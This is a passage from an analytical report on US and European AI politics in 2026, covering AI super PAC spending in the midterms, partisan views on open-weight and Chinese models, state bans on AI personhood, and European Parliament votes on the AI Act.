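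The two networks that supported candidates each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, ran an advertisement saying that Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an advertisement for Chris Gober, whom its Republican arm supported, called him a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes both advertisements. Voters can easily tell a candidate's party from slogans like these, but not where either party stands on AI, so this spending probably did little to sort them by party on the issue.

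AI money was more partisan counting donations to groups with no special focus on AI. Singh (2026), in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, reports that Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. That was almost as much as the industry-aligned AI groups combined had spent on candidates by November 6.

MAGA Inc. spent $471 million and finished with practically nothing left, according to filings released on December 3 (Political Wire, *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash*, 2026). It spent more than $170 million of that in the final three weeks (Greenwood, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms*, 2026). That total is about six and a half times what all the AI-focused super PACs had reported by November 6. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million to spend on later elections.

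### Money in primaries and safe seats

The most expensive contest over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. The two large networks spent $21.3 million on it, about 42 percent of their spending on primaries. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a coauthor of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

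After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge that the companies had realized how unpopular AI had become.

A super PAC can also raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win without its help. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they* (2026) shows that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm similarly spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, in primaries that were never close.

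The network spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate: between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage also lists two competitive House races that the network lost. It backed Laurie Buckhout in one of them, in North Carolina, but *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records that money as primary spending.

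### Did AI money or the Democratic wave decide these races?

Republican groups that weren't focused on AI lost just as badly. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general election spending went to the winning side, using filings through November 13.

| Super PAC | Supports | Spent in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Senate Republicans | $345.1 million | 3% |
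| CLF | House Republicans | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Senate Democrats | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | House Democrats | $275.8 million | 91% |

Almost anyone who spent money supporting Republicans in close races would have spent most of it on losing candidates. Groups that attacked those Republicans would have looked successful whatever their advertisements were about. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim 11 wins out of 11 between them, but both opposed Husted, so they had ten different targets, nine of them Republicans. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

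Public First's results are more informative because it supported candidates in both parties for the same reason. The four general election Democrats Gage names all won, while four of the five Republicans lost. If a reputation for supporting AI safety won many votes, it should have helped those Republicans too. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican Scott Singer and Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won. The candidates' party predicted these results better than which AI group supported them. The comparison is imperfect because Public First may have picked stronger Democrats than Republicans, and voters may not have known what its candidates thought about AI.

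### The 13 defeated "boosters"

The day after the election, Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. It concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of AI had been the most likely to lose. But the tally alone doesn't show whether boosters lost at a higher rate than other Republicans, because it doesn't include how many of the Republicans who won were boosters.

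Suppose that 200 House Republicans ran for reelection and 15 lost. The table shows two possibilities that both fit Newsweek's count.

| Boosters among the 185 winners | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 161 (87%) | 13 of 174, or 7% | 2 of 26, or 8% |
| 87 (47%) | 13 of 100, or 13% | 2 of 100, or 2% |

Boosters were no more likely to lose than anyone else in the first case, but more than six times as likely in the second.

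The true share was probably closer to the first case. NOTUS had classified nearly 70 percent of the Republicans it scored as positive towards AI. If 70 percent of House Republicans were boosters on Newsweek's scale too, 15 chosen at random would include at least 13 boosters about 13 percent of the time. Newsweek's tally would then be slightly unusual, but it would be weak evidence that anyone lost a seat because they supported AI. Newsweek also made its tally before news organizations had called every race.

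Even a complete count would not show whether supporting AI hurt Republican candidates. Republicans in competitive suburban districts might support AI more than those in safe rural ones, and they would lose more often in any Democratic wave. A fair comparison would match Republicans who supported AI with other Republicans whose districts had voted the same way in 2024.

### How could researchers isolate an AI effect?

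One approach is to compare how votes changed in places that faced a new data center and in similar places that did not:

**effect = swing to Democrats near proposed data centers − swing in similar places without one**

If the Democratic share rose by 9 points near proposed data centers and by 7 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 2 points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the national wave, which raises both. This only works if both groups of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Developers look for cheap land and power, which may be more common in areas that were already changing politically. Researchers could reduce this problem by using as the comparison group places where a company announced its plans shortly after the election. Developers also found those places attractive, but voters did not yet know about the projects.

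The subtraction also removes any effect that was the same across the country. If Democratic advertisements about data centers persuaded as many people in towns without a data center as in towns with one, the estimate would be zero even though the issue had won votes.

A campaign could measure the effect of the advertisements by randomly assigning precincts to receive messages about data centers, messages about prices, or neither. Official precinct results would show whether the messages changed votes, without relying on voters to explain their decisions. Leading the Future says it will stay active through 2028, and its opponents also plan to continue, so both sides will have the money and opportunity to run this experiment.

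## Do open models divide the parties?

Politicians with a position on open models, which the public can download, don't divide neatly by party. In 2024, the Biden administration advised against restricting these models. A year later, the Trump administration endorsed them, although it had revoked Biden's main order on AI. Data centers became a campaign issue partly because people could see where companies wanted to build them, but few voters would notice whether a developer makes its model open.

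### Why does one policy appeal to opponents?

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's trained parameters, or weights, on servers it controls, so it can charge for each use, refuse requests and cut customers off. Anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy of an open model and retrain it for a new purpose. This helps a small company that doesn't want to depend on a competitor, but it also helps a criminal who wants to write malware. The developer can't recall those copies, and users can often remove the safeguards, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

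| Argument | Who has used it | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies need an alternative to the largest developers | Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission, some venture investors | Openness |
| People can escape a company's political bias | JD Vance | Openness |
| Criminals can misuse a model that nobody can recall | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, many AI safety groups | Limits |
| China can copy American models | Some investors and security experts | Limits |
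| Without American open models, companies will rely on Chinese ones | Trump's AI Action Plan, Republican committee chairmen | American openness |

Fear of China can be a reason to favor or oppose limits on open models, depending on which country has the best ones. If the best open models are American, publishing them gives Chinese developers something to build on. In November 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Meta model. But if the best open models are Chinese, limits on American ones leave companies with fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

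### From a warning to an endorsement

In February 2023, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model appeared online within days. On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes their complaint that anyone could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". Their letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023) listed fraud, malware and harassment among the dangers.

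Adam Thierer, the free-market analyst who later criticized Trump's order on early access, called the Senate letter to Meta a threat to open source. He added in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* that companies with closed models sometimes want open competitors to disappear.

Investors disagreed about open models. Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that open-source AI should be free to spread and compete. In March 2024, Vinod Khosla compared publishing advanced AI to publishing the Manhattan Project. Andreessen's firm had invested in Mistral, a French developer of open models, and Khosla's had invested in OpenAI. Each position suited the investor's business, though both men may have believed what they said.

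That month Vance, then a Republican senator, called open source the solution to left-wing bias in AI. In July, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote that open models could increase innovation and consumer choice. Its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, made a similar case to start-up founders. Vance had praised Khan's work that February, so their agreement on open models was part of a wider suspicion of large technology companies.

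On July 30, 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency published the main federal study of open models (NTIA, 2024). The agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them, arguing that they made AI more available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

The conclusion rested on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. If a criminal can already find the instructions a model would give by using a search engine, for example, publishing the weights adds little danger. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes this method. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, summarized the result as a finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. That left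 room for restrictions later if open models became more capable.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, kept much of this policy. It said developers should decide whether to release their models, but asked the government to create a supportive environment for open ones. It also argued that American open models could become global standards, a reason that was less prominent in the earlier debate. Federal policy on open models hardly changed, even though the parties were trading places on how much they trusted the government to regulate AI.

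### How did Chinese models change the debate?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that could compete with leading American ones at a much lower cost. Hawley responded with a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. The next month, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. Hawley and Blumenthal had worried about an American company's release in 2023, but now members of both parties could oppose an open model because it was Chinese, without opposing openness.

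The pressure grew in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat leading American ones on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this concerning and warned that the United States might lose its lead. He opposed new rules both when he gave this warning and when he said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" because Trump's light regulation was working, as TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports.

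Some officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models and discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies working with the developers, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that a ban could entrench the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, because American companies were increasingly using Chinese models to save money.

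The industry objected. Twenty-five technology companies signed a letter arguing that American leadership depended on open models (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*). Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said American companies should be allowed to use Chinese ones. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run either kind, so it gains when more of them run AI themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban. His position is harder to explain by commercial interest, since a ban would have removed cheap competitors, though stating it publicly did OpenAI little harm.

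The Decoder reports that after the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. The companies' objections may not have been the only reason. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation had found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models, which made a ban look less urgent.

The White House left open models out of the voluntary AI framework it finalized in August. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models because it relies on developers' cooperation. The administration did not treat open models as a high priority either. Its list of 15 critical technologies that month included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto,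 not open-weight AI*, 2026).

Officials and legislators found it easier to agree on punishing theft. They accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. PBS reported that the administration had promised a crackdown and that Bill Huizenga, a Republican, had sponsored a bill to impose sanctions on the companies responsible. By mid-October, however, the government had not put Chinese open-model developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

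The Entity List would be a weak tool in any case, because it limits what Americans may export to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading the company's models. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already on the list when it released what the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the open model most capable of cyberattacks to date.

That example comes from a November report by two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Chinese equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the chairmen's investigation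 of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used Chinese models for tasks such as coding and customer assistance.

The chairmen also complain that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses. In 2023, FTC staff under Khan warned about companies that start open to attract users and close later. Republicans now use this Democratic argument about monopoly to warn about dependence on China.

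Their first recommendation, building an American alternative, would solve only part of the problem they describe. They warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. An American open model with the same abilities could be just as dangerous unless its developer found safeguards that were harder to remove. This is why Hedlin wants the government to make safer open models a national priority.

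### Is there a party gap to measure?

There is little direct evidence of a party gap on open models. Polls on AI have mostly asked about regulation, jobs, companies and data centers. Newsweek's scorecard graded members of Congress in five areas, none of which was open models. California's SB 1047 covered audits and safety plans as well as model release, so the votes on it can't be read as votes on openness alone.

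One recent bill comes closer. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Republican, proposed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to American open models and publish assessments of Chinese ones. A House subcommittee approved it on September 1, 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

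Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, called the bill partisan. But his objections were to its vague language and the open-ended authority it would give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Pallone 2026, *Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of 12 Bills*). He did not argue against open models, and he hoped for a compromise. The Commerce Department supported open models under Biden, so some Democrats might accept a similar bill under a different secretary.

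The House has had little chance to settle the question. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

Even a good poll could miss a division among people who follow the subject. Suppose that 10 percent of each party's supporters understand what an open model is. Of these informed supporters, 80 percent in one party and 20 percent in the other want to restrict open models. Everyone else answers at random and splits evenly. The poll would then show 53 percent support for restrictions in the first party and 47 percent in the second. Party would explain 36 percent of the variation among informed supporters, but less than half of 1 percent among all respondents.

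A better survey would therefore first ask whether people had heard of open models. It could then randomly assign them to read about an American developer, a Chinese developer or one whose nationality isn't given. If the party gap appeared only for Chinese models, it would reflect views of China rather than open models.

### The exemption in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, partly exempts open models. Their developers can skip some of the technical documentation required for closed models, but they must still follow copyright rules and summarize their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses one.

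GitHub and Hugging Face, which host open software and models, campaigned for exemptions in 2023. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. Their leaders were a centrist president, a Social Democratic chancellor and a right-wing prime minister. France and Germany each had a prominent AI start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that wanted lighter rules. National industry predicted the governments' positions better than left and right did, although they were defending closed models as well as open ones.

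### Which explanation fits best?

Distrust of large platforms explains why Khan and Vance could agree, but it doesn't explain the position of Hawley, who distrusts Meta as much as anyone in the Senate and criticized it for losing control of a model. When a large company releases the model, opposing the company's power and supporting openness can lead to different policies.

Fear of China explains the timing of the recent debate better. It gave both parties a reason to restrict Chinese models and Republicans a reason to promote American ones. But if fear alone had driven policy, a ban would have been likely in July 2026, when officials were most alarmed. Instead, the administration changed course after companies objected, which suggests that commercial interests mattered at least as much.

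Those interests were also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's technology allies quarreled publicly over how to respond to Kimi K3, with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wanting to let the free market work. Companies that sell chips or use cheap models gain from openness, while developers of closed models may lose customers. Since each side can lobby both parties, neither party has an obvious position to adopt.

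Companies probably have this influence because few voters are watching closely enough to object, as the theory of Bawn and colleagues would predict. Hedlin found in September 2026 that what to do about open models was receiving surprisingly little attention, even as AI safety dominated the news. Company interests therefore seem to explain American policy best, within limits set by fear of China.

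A serious attack could change that. The House chairmen describe breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If a similar attack happened in the United States, both parties could blame China. But if the attacker had used an American open model, Democrats could blame an administration that had encouraged its release, and Republicans would have to decide whether to defend it.

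## Do the parties differ over rights for AI systems?

Few voters have had reason to think about rights for AI systems, but state legislators have already voted on them. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have proposed bills to rule out such rights, and four states have passed them. Republicans have led the effort. Utah Democrats opposed a bill that also ruled out rights for lakes and animals, but most Oklahoma Democrats voted for a bill about AI.

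### Three different kinds of rights

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, such as a right to own property or a duty to pay damages. Humans and corporations both have it. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, points out that the law can grant personhood for a single purpose, so a right to liberty, for example, doesn't bring a right to vote.

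A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status because it can suffer. Moral status is separate from legal rights such as owning property, which a corporation has even though it can't suffer. Much of the debate about AI systems is over whether they could have subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that some AI system already had subjective experience and a 60 percent chance that one would by 2100.

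Companies also claim speech rights for what their chatbots produce. These rights would belong to the company or its users, so a court could accept them without treating the AI as a person, and a ban on AI personhood would not affect them. When the mother of a Florida teenager sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to treat those words as speech at that early stage of the case.

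Neither party has been consistent about companies' speech. Many Democrats condemned the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let corporations spend freely on election messages. Republican legislators in Texas and Florida later tried to stop social media companies from removing certain posts, and the companies invoked the First Amendment in response.

### From rivers to chatbots

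AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) traces bans on AI personhood to a 2022 Idaho law that denied personhood to environmental entities, animals, inanimate objects and AI. That first ban was mostly about things other than AI. Campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal rights for rivers and animals, and ChatGPT did not exist yet.

Utah's 2024 law has a similar origin. Activists wanted the state to recognize the Great Salt Lake's right to exist, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI with bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

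North Dakota's 2023 law had more to do with technology. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributes it to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reports that the law's sponsor, Cole Christensen, said AI had expanded in ways nobody could have anticipated.

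Since 2025, most new bills have dealt directly with AI. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying. The Missouri bill would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager (Didonna, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, 2026). Tennessee became the fourth state with a ban after its legislature passed a bill in April 2026 (JD Supra, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026).

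| State and year | Sponsor | Main concern | Result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Tammy Nichols (R) | Rights for nature and animals | Law |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Cole Christensen (R) | AI in human government | Law |
| Utah, 2024 | Walt Brooks (R) | Rights for nature | Law |
| Ohio, 2025 | Thaddeus Claggett (R) | Accountability, human uniqueness | Not passed |
| Missouri, 2026 | Mike Moon (R) | Marriage, property, company control | Not passed |
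| Oklahoma, 2026 | Cody Maynard (R) | Accountability, harm to minors | Passed the House |

These laws change little for now, because AI systems have no legal rights. Their main effect is to prevent judges from recognizing such rights later.

### Did Democrats oppose the bans?

In Utah, the parties differed over a bill to define personhood. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the state Senate passed it 19 to 6, along party lines. All six Senate Democrats voted no. The House had passed it 58 to 11, so at least three of the 14 Democrats there did not vote against it.

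But it was environmentalists who asked the governor for a veto, and the lake was the bill's most immediate target. A Democrat who wanted to keep legal rights for the lake possible had to vote against the whole bill, including the part about AI. The vote fits the parties' older division over the environment and is weak evidence of what Democrats thought about rights for AI systems.

The Oklahoma vote is better evidence. The state's House passed Maynard's bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Republicans held 81 of the 101 seats, so at least 13 of the 20 Democrats voted for the bill and at most two voted against it.

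Two states are too few to establish a national pattern. All four bans come from states with Republican legislatures, where Democrats may save their effort for bills that affect people sooner. Still, the bans on AI personhood have met almost no organized opposition anywhere, and Democrats seem to have mostly left the issue to Republicans so far.

### Do liberals care more about AI systems?

The longest-running surveys on this subject are the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies moral concern for nonhumans. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) surveyed 1,232 American adults in late 2021. They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The percentages leave out people with no opinion.

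| View of sentient AI, 2021 | Agree |
|---|---|
| It deserves respect | 75% |
| Welfare standards should protect it | 59% |
| Developers should be banned from creating it | 58% |
| It deserves to be included in the moral circle | 48% |
| It should have legal rights | 37% |

Many people would treat a sentient machine kindly but not give it rights. Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI had grown to 66 percent by late 2024. Such a ban can appeal to people who worry that the machines would suffer, as well as to those who are afraid of them.

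Political orientation predicted only some of the answers in 2021. In a separate survey of 1,099 adults in 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found that political orientation was among the most consistent predictors of attitudes towards AI, along with age, gender, religion and exposure to stories about AI.

The 2024 survey makes it possible to estimate how much ideology matters. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the same questions from a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people and from 1,510 people on Prolific, an online research platform. It then calculates how much of the difference between the samples came from politics, age, income and other characteristics.

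One set of questions was about how people should treat sentient AI, including whether it is wrong to torture it. On a seven-point scale, the representative sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample 3.79, a gap of 0.19. Politics contributed −26.8 percent of that gap. The minus sign means that the Prolific sample, which was more liberal, should have scored higher on account of its politics, by 0.268 × 0.19, or about 0.05 points. The samples' average ideology differed by 0.31 on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, so:

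**effect of one step towards the conservative end = −0.05 / 0.31 ≈ −0.16 points**

If each step on the ideology scale has the same effect, very conservative people score about two-thirds of a point lower than otherwise similar very liberal people. The reported standard error implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so ideology would explain only about 1 percent of the variation. For support for bans on sentient AI and similar technologies, the same calculation gives an effect close to zero.

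Other surveys also found less support on the right. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 American internet users about 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots, such as rights to enter contracts, hold a nationality and receive payment. They scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Liberals and moderates both scored at least 0.21 points higher than conservatives, and people under 35 scored at least 0.28 points higher than older people. On average, people opposed every right except protection from cruel treatment. Dreksler and colleagues found that people further to the right were less supportive of protecting AI with subjective experience.

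All these studies asked about ideology, not party, so they don't measure a party gap. They also asked about something most people had never considered, and the answers were easy to change. Some of Lima's participants read about corporations, a river in New Zealand and other nonhumans that already have legal rights. Reading this for a minute or two raised their average support by 0.41 points, nearly twice the minimum difference between conservatives and everyone else. If party leaders took opposite sides, many voters could probably change their minds just as easily.

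### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament considered AI personhood before any American state banned it. A draft report by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, suggested that the most advanced robots might receive "the status of electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". The purpose was to help compensate people injured by robots. If a robot that learns from experience injures someone in a way nobody could have predicted, it may be hard to prove that its maker or owner was at fault, but an electronic person with its own assets or insurance could pay the victim.

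Lima and colleagues write that the final version proposed only "a specific legal status" for sufficiently autonomous robots. It still described electronic persons as responsible for repairing damage, but no longer as holders of rights. Parliament adopted it in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123.

Left and right clashed over Delvaux's report, but mainly about jobs. Delvaux complained that the conservative and liberal groups had refused to consider how robots might harm employment. The best-known attack on electronic personhood came from outside the parties, in a 2018 open letter signed by more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics. They objected partly because personhood could let manufacturers escape responsibility. Parliament backed away from the idea in 2020, when it adopted a resolution that said AI systems had no legal personality.

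### Which way could the issue sort?

Religious belief is one reason to expect Republicans to oppose rights for AI. Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, has invoked the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and said that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws that declare embryos to be people, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. The belief that all human life, and only human life, is sacred would explain both positions. But some people defend embryos on the grounds that embryos have the potential to become people, and a similar argument could one day favor AI.

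Sponsors' statements show that religion motivates some legislators. The evidence on voters is weaker. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 36 percent of the Prolific sample reported no religion, agnosticism or atheism, compared with 22 percent of the representative sample, yet the Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI. This suggests that a more secular public wouldn't automatically favor AI rights, but the samples differed in too many other ways to prove that religion increases moral concern for AI.

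Others expect Democrats to support AI rights because the left has campaigned to extend rights to excluded groups, and value-based theories of sorting would predict the same. The surveys offer some support, since liberals show slightly more concern. Pauketat and colleagues found in 2021 that people who cared more about animals and the environment tended to care more about sentient AI. But people who care about animals won't necessarily demand rights for AI, and the Oklahoma vote gives no sign that Democratic legislators see AI as another excluded group.

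Distrust of companies pushes both parties towards banning AI personhood. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, worried that the operator of a self-driving car could blame the AI for a crash. Claggett's bill in Ohio aims to prevent the same excuse, according to Evans (2025), in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*. A Democrat who wants to hold technology companies liable could make the same argument. Many progressives also dislike corporate personhood. Brooks, the Republican behind Utah's law, said he believed only human beings should be persons under the law, which, taken literally, would exclude corporations.

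Some scholars think the bans could make accountability harder. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that if advanced AI systems could own property and sign contracts, the law could punish them by taking their assets, as it does with corporations. AI Frontiers considers the idea worth studying but warns that an AI system with property rights could accumulate wealth and power at people's expense, and that a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" with votes. These risks give politicians in either party a reason to oppose such rights.

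Attachment to AI companions could create a constituency for AI rights. Maynard told the Oklahoma Voice that people were trying to marry their companions, a remark quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Dreksler and colleagues found more support for protecting AI among people who use generative AI, but that may be because people who already like AI use it more. If attachment increases support, it may do so similarly in both parties, because Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to use chatbots in Pew's February 2026 survey.

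In the 2023 survey, people who saw AI as more threatening tended to be less concerned about how humans treat it. A party that campaigns against AI companies, as many Democrats did in 2026, may therefore attract voters who have little sympathy for AI systems. This could offset liberals' slight tendency to care more about these systems.

A dispute between companies could still make the issue partisan. Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain" and has begun to assess the model's welfare, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". President Trump has called Anthropic a radical-left company. If he also attacked its work on AI welfare, Republicans might come to see concern for AI systems as a Democratic position. There is no evidence that this has happened.

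So far, legislators have only considered bills that would deny rights to AI. A Democrat can support a ban on AI personhood and still want to forbid cruelty to a sentient machine, just as the law forbids cruelty to dogs without making them legal persons. A bill to set welfare standards for AI would require legislators in both parties to take a position on whether AI has moral status.

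## Do AI disputes follow party lines outside the United States?

Outside the United States, major AI laws have usually won votes from both left and right. South Korea's legislature passed its main AI law with a single vote against, and about 85 percent of the members who voted in the European Parliament supported the European Union's AI Act. Parties have divided more when an AI proposal touched an older dispute, such as the one over online speech in Brazil.

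### Did the coalition behind Europe's AI Act change?

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups that combine parties from many countries. From left to right, the main ones are The Left, the Greens, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew Europe, the center-right European People's Party (EPP) and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). The Patriots for Europe and the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) are further right. The EPP is the largest group but holds only about a quarter of the seats, so every law needs a coalition.

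The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on some of the duties to allow more time to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Stieffatre reported in *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* that the idea of a delay was already gaining support in Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany.

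The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act that November. Parliament adopted a negotiating position on this "AI omnibus" in March 2026 and approved the final deal in June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The deal postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and banned tools that make fake nude images (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

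The table shows the percentage of voting members in each group who voted in favor, so abstentions count as not in favor. The figures for the negotiating position come from counting names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026). HowTheyVote.eu provides the figures for the final omnibus (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*) and for the convention, a human rights treaty on AI (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

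| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, March 2026 | Omnibus, June 2026 | AI convention, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14 | 24 | 20 | 98 |
| Greens | 91 | 79 | 76 | 100 |
| S&D | 99 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| Renew | 90 | 83 | 84 | 100 |
| EPP | 97 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| ECR | 64 | 100 | 17 | 4 |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots (2026) | 77 | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| ESN | none yet | 93 | 0 | 0 |
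| All members | 85 | 89 | 65 | 72 |
| Variation explained by group | 32 | 38 | 53 | 92 |

The last row uses the general formula for several parties and treats members without a group as one more group.

The EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens supplied most of the votes both for the AI Act (420 of 523) and for delaying parts of it in June 2026 (373 of 423). Most ECR members also supported the original Act, as did most members of Identity and Democracy, many of whose parties later joined the Patriots. But most ECR, Patriot and ESN members abstained on the delay.

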